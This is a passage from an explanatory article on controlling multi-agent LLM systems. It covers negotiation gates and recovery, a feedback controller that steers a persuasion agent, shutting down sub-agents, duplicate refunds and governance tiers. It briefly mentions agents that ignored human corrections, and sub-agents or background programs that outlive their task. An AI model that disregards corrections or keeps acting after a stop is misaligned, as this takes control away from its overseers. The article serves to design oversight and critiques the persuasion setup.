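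A label showing that Sonnet had just created the file without a source would have given the agents reason to doubt the contact list. But they had already ignored direct corrections from people, so they might have ignored the label too. A program that rejected an empty file as a contact list would not have depended on their judgment.

### A negotiation that gets stuck

Nakatsu and Wang (2026) tested several remedies on stalled conversations in *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*. In their October study, agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to get a sales meeting with a simulated executive. A language model wrote the executive's replies, but a fixed program searched each message for certain phrases to decide whether to grant the meeting. In the first scenario, a message had to mention overworked analysts and offer extra research capacity.

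On each turn, three agents drafted messages and voted for the best one, which took six model calls. In one version, a supervising model also planned each turn according to written rules. Another version added a second supervising model to review the chosen message, and a rule-based gate that rejected any message without a question mark. Each version ran five times.

| Version | Meetings | Model calls in each stalled run |
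|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 0 of 5 | 24 |
| Three agents, written rules and a planner | 1 of 5 | 28 |
| The same, with a reviewer and the gate | 2 of 5 | 32–33 |

In the stalled runs, the agents sent four fluent messages, none of which met the executive's condition, and a fixed rule based on repeated rejections then ended the run. The supervising models never restarted a stalled conversation, and they made these runs 17% to 38% more expensive. All three meetings came from the first message. Because the rule ended every stalled run at turn four, the study does not show whether more turns would have helped. With only five runs per version, the difference between no meetings and two could easily be due to chance.

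In the second scenario, the executive refused to proceed unless the agents opened a link to a confidentiality agreement, which their rules forbade. A fixed rule detected this deadlock in all 15 runs. In five of them, the software then stopped, and none led to a meeting. In another five, it erased the agents' conversation history, left the executive's memory intact and sent a fixed recovery message. All five of these runs led to a meeting.

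The gate was on in both groups, so the experiment compares the gate alone with the gate plus recovery. The runs without recovery ended as soon as the rule detected the deadlock, so the experiment does not show whether the agents could have recovered by themselves. Nakatsu and Wang also knew which phrases the executive's program would accept and wrote the recovery message to include them.

Erasing the history cannot have affected these results, because the recovery message was the same whatever the agents remembered, and the program checked only that message when deciding whether to accept it. Erasing the history might help agents that have to continue a conversation, but this experiment did not test that. A company that tries this should keep a copy of the history elsewhere, or it will lose the record of what went wrong.

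In the last five runs, a model wrote the recovery message from instructions that did not mention every requirement. A program that checked for the required phrases rejected all five messages and sent the fixed message instead. The check was stricter than the executive's own rule, so some of the rejected messages might have worked. A supervising model was a poor safeguard here because it approved four of the five messages even though they lacked phrases the check required.

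### Steering with a feedback controller

A feedback controller makes corrections during a conversation instead of waiting until a limit is reached. Cruise control works this way, giving the engine more power when a car slows down on a hill. *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego, August 2026) applied the idea to a simulated financial website. One agent, playing the site's assistant, tried to persuade another, playing a visitor, to contact a financial advisor.

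The visitor agent regularly reported its resistance as a number, and the controller compared this with a target. If eₜ is the target minus the resistance at turn t, the controller's output is

uₜ = Kₚeₜ + Kᵢ(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₜ) + K_d(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

The three terms respond to the current gap, to gaps that persist, and to the change in the gap since the last turn. The K values determine how much each term counts. In the study's worked example, the target is 0.15, the K values are 1, 0.2 and 0.5, and the visitor's resistance over four turns is 0.55, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.49.

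| Term | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Current gap | 1 × (0.15 − 0.49) | −0.340 |
| Accumulated gaps | 0.2 × (−0.40 − 0.37 − 0.35 − 0.34) | −0.292 |
| Change in the gap | 0.5 × (−0.34 + 0.35) | +0.005 |
| Output | | −0.627 |

The accumulated gaps matter most in a stall, when the current gap hardly changes from turn to turn but the sum keeps growing. This makes the controller push harder the longer the stall lasts.

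The software uses the output to limit which resistance score the visitor agent may report next. If the score has been falling, it may not rise. The published rule for a stalled conversation allows the score to stay the same or rise, even though the controller is supposed to lower it.

The evaluation covered 60,425 simulated sessions. With the full system, 78.1% of visitors chose to contact an advisor and ended with a resistance score below 0.40, compared with 46.1% when the assistant had only written instructions. This is weak evidence for the controller because the controller restricts the resistance score, which is part of the definition of success. Some visitors may have counted as successes only because the software did not let them report more resistance.

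The full system also had a program that chose among four kinds of content and another that estimated what the visitor wanted. The comparison removed both along with the controller, so it cannot show how much the controller contributed. Liss and colleagues attribute 97% of the variation between test conditions to the choice of policy, but "policy" here means the program that chose the content, and they compared its effect only with the effect of different assumptions about how visitors react.

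The benefit depended heavily on the type of visitor. For two of the six types, the contact rate rose from about 1% to more than 60%, while three others had rates above 90% even without the system. For bereaved visitors, the rate fell from 90.1% to 65.6%.

All the visitors were language models, and real people do not report a resistance score as they chat. The target also reflected the company's interest in getting people to contact an advisor, which a visitor may not share. If a controller for the refund ticket aimed to reduce disagreement, it could make the agents friendlier without getting the customer her money. The number of unresolved problems would be a better target.

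### Stopping what the agents have started

Ending a conversation does not necessarily end the work. The two programs that Ash started for a researcher could keep running after the conversation was over. Sub-agents can outlive the agent that created them, and a scheduled job can wake agents that have already stopped. To stop a task completely, the software has to:

1. block new tool actions for the task;
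2. cancel its scheduled jobs and retries;
3. stop every agent, sub-agent and background program that is working on it;
4. list the actions that have already taken effect.

The software can do this only if it knows which programs belong to the task, so it has to label each one when an agent starts it. Reid and colleagues recommend that an orchestrator pass a shutdown signal to all its sub-agents, with a time limit on each agent and caps on the number of sub-agents and the resources they use in case the signal does not arrive. For example, if a sub-agent's permissions expire after 10 minutes unless the orchestrator renews them, a sub-agent that loses contact can act for at most 10 more minutes.

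If a sudden stop interrupts billing after it has sent a refund but before recording it, a retry may send the money again. The payment tool can prevent this by giving each refund an identifier and rejecting repeats. A refund from billing and a credit from support for the same overcharge are separate requests, so to prevent that double payment, both tools have to use an identifier for the disputed charge.

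If the customer has already received both payments, ending the agents' conversation leaves her with $40 too much, so somebody has to reverse one payment. Software can often restore a changed file from a saved copy, but this may erase useful work that other agents have done since. Nobody can reliably take back an email once the recipient has read it.

It is safer to delay actions that are hard to reverse. If the company holds refunds and credits until the end of the day, a program can compare all the payments for each charge and cancel duplicates before any money moves. However, every customer then has to wait, including those whose refunds are correct.

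### Who can apply each remedy

Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of governance. Under singular governance, one organization controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organizations run agents under shared rules, as sellers do in an online marketplace. In open environments, the agents have no common authority. An organization has less control over the whole interaction at each successive tier.

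The support and billing agents belong to the same company, which can change their instructions, limit the whole ticket and stop everything at once. But if the customer uses her own AI agent to write to the company, the loop includes an agent the company does not control. For this reason, Reid and colleagues warn that companies may wrongly treat a customer-facing system as fully under their control.

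When several organizations share rules, some remedies have to come from their agreement or the platform. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorizes an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers in an online marketplace. During several days of negotiation, the company corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The buyer could have prevented this by making the agent check again before closing the deal. Once the seller has accepted, the buyer needs a cooling-off period or a dispute process, which only the marketplace can provide.

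Shared forms also need shared definitions of their fields. One company may use "deadline" for the day goods leave the warehouse, while another uses it for the day they arrive. Software can confirm that the field contains a date, but the companies' agreement has to specify what the date means.

Crowding is especially hard for one company to solve alone. In the job-queue example, a company that restrained its own agents would lose slots to the others. The platform can remove the incentive to crowd by giving each participant a quota. Reid and colleagues also propose automatic slowdowns when total demand becomes too high, with thresholds kept secret by the platform so that agents cannot exploit them.

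In an open environment, a company can restrict its agent to a narrow job with few tools, or it can rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation. Reid and colleagues consider most of the infrastructure for such standards immature, although parts of it exist. For example, a Mastercard service launched in Australia in January 2026 lets merchants and banks recognize purchases an AI agent makes for a cardholder. Knowing who sent an agent makes it easier to trace a bad transaction, but doesn't give anyone the authority to settle a dispute over it.

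The table applies these distinctions to the remedies for the refund ticket and similar failures.

| Remedy | One organization | Several under shared rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the whole task | The organization | The platform, if it can count every agent's turns | Nobody, though each company can limit its own agent |
| Fixed order or quota | The organization | The platform | Whoever operates the resource |
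| Ruling on a dispute or conflicting orders | A manager with authority over all the agents | The person or body named in the agreement | Nobody, unless both sides accept an arbitrator |
| Structured handoffs | The organization | The agreement defines the terms and the platform enforces the format | Companies that adopt the same standard |
| Final check against the request | The organization | Each company for its own work, or the platform if it has the full record | Each company for its own work |
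| Complete stop | The organization | Each company for its own agents; the platform can suspend participants | Each company for its own agents |
| Reversal | The organization, within its own systems | The platform, through a cooling-off period or dispute process | The other side has to agree |

Reid and colleagues offer a framework for choosing controls, but they do not test how well those controls work. The framework is most useful for finding remedies that a company cannot apply alone. A company dealing with an unknown agent can still end the exchange after a fixed number of turns and refuse to refund the same charge twice, because neither remedy needs the other agent's cooperation.
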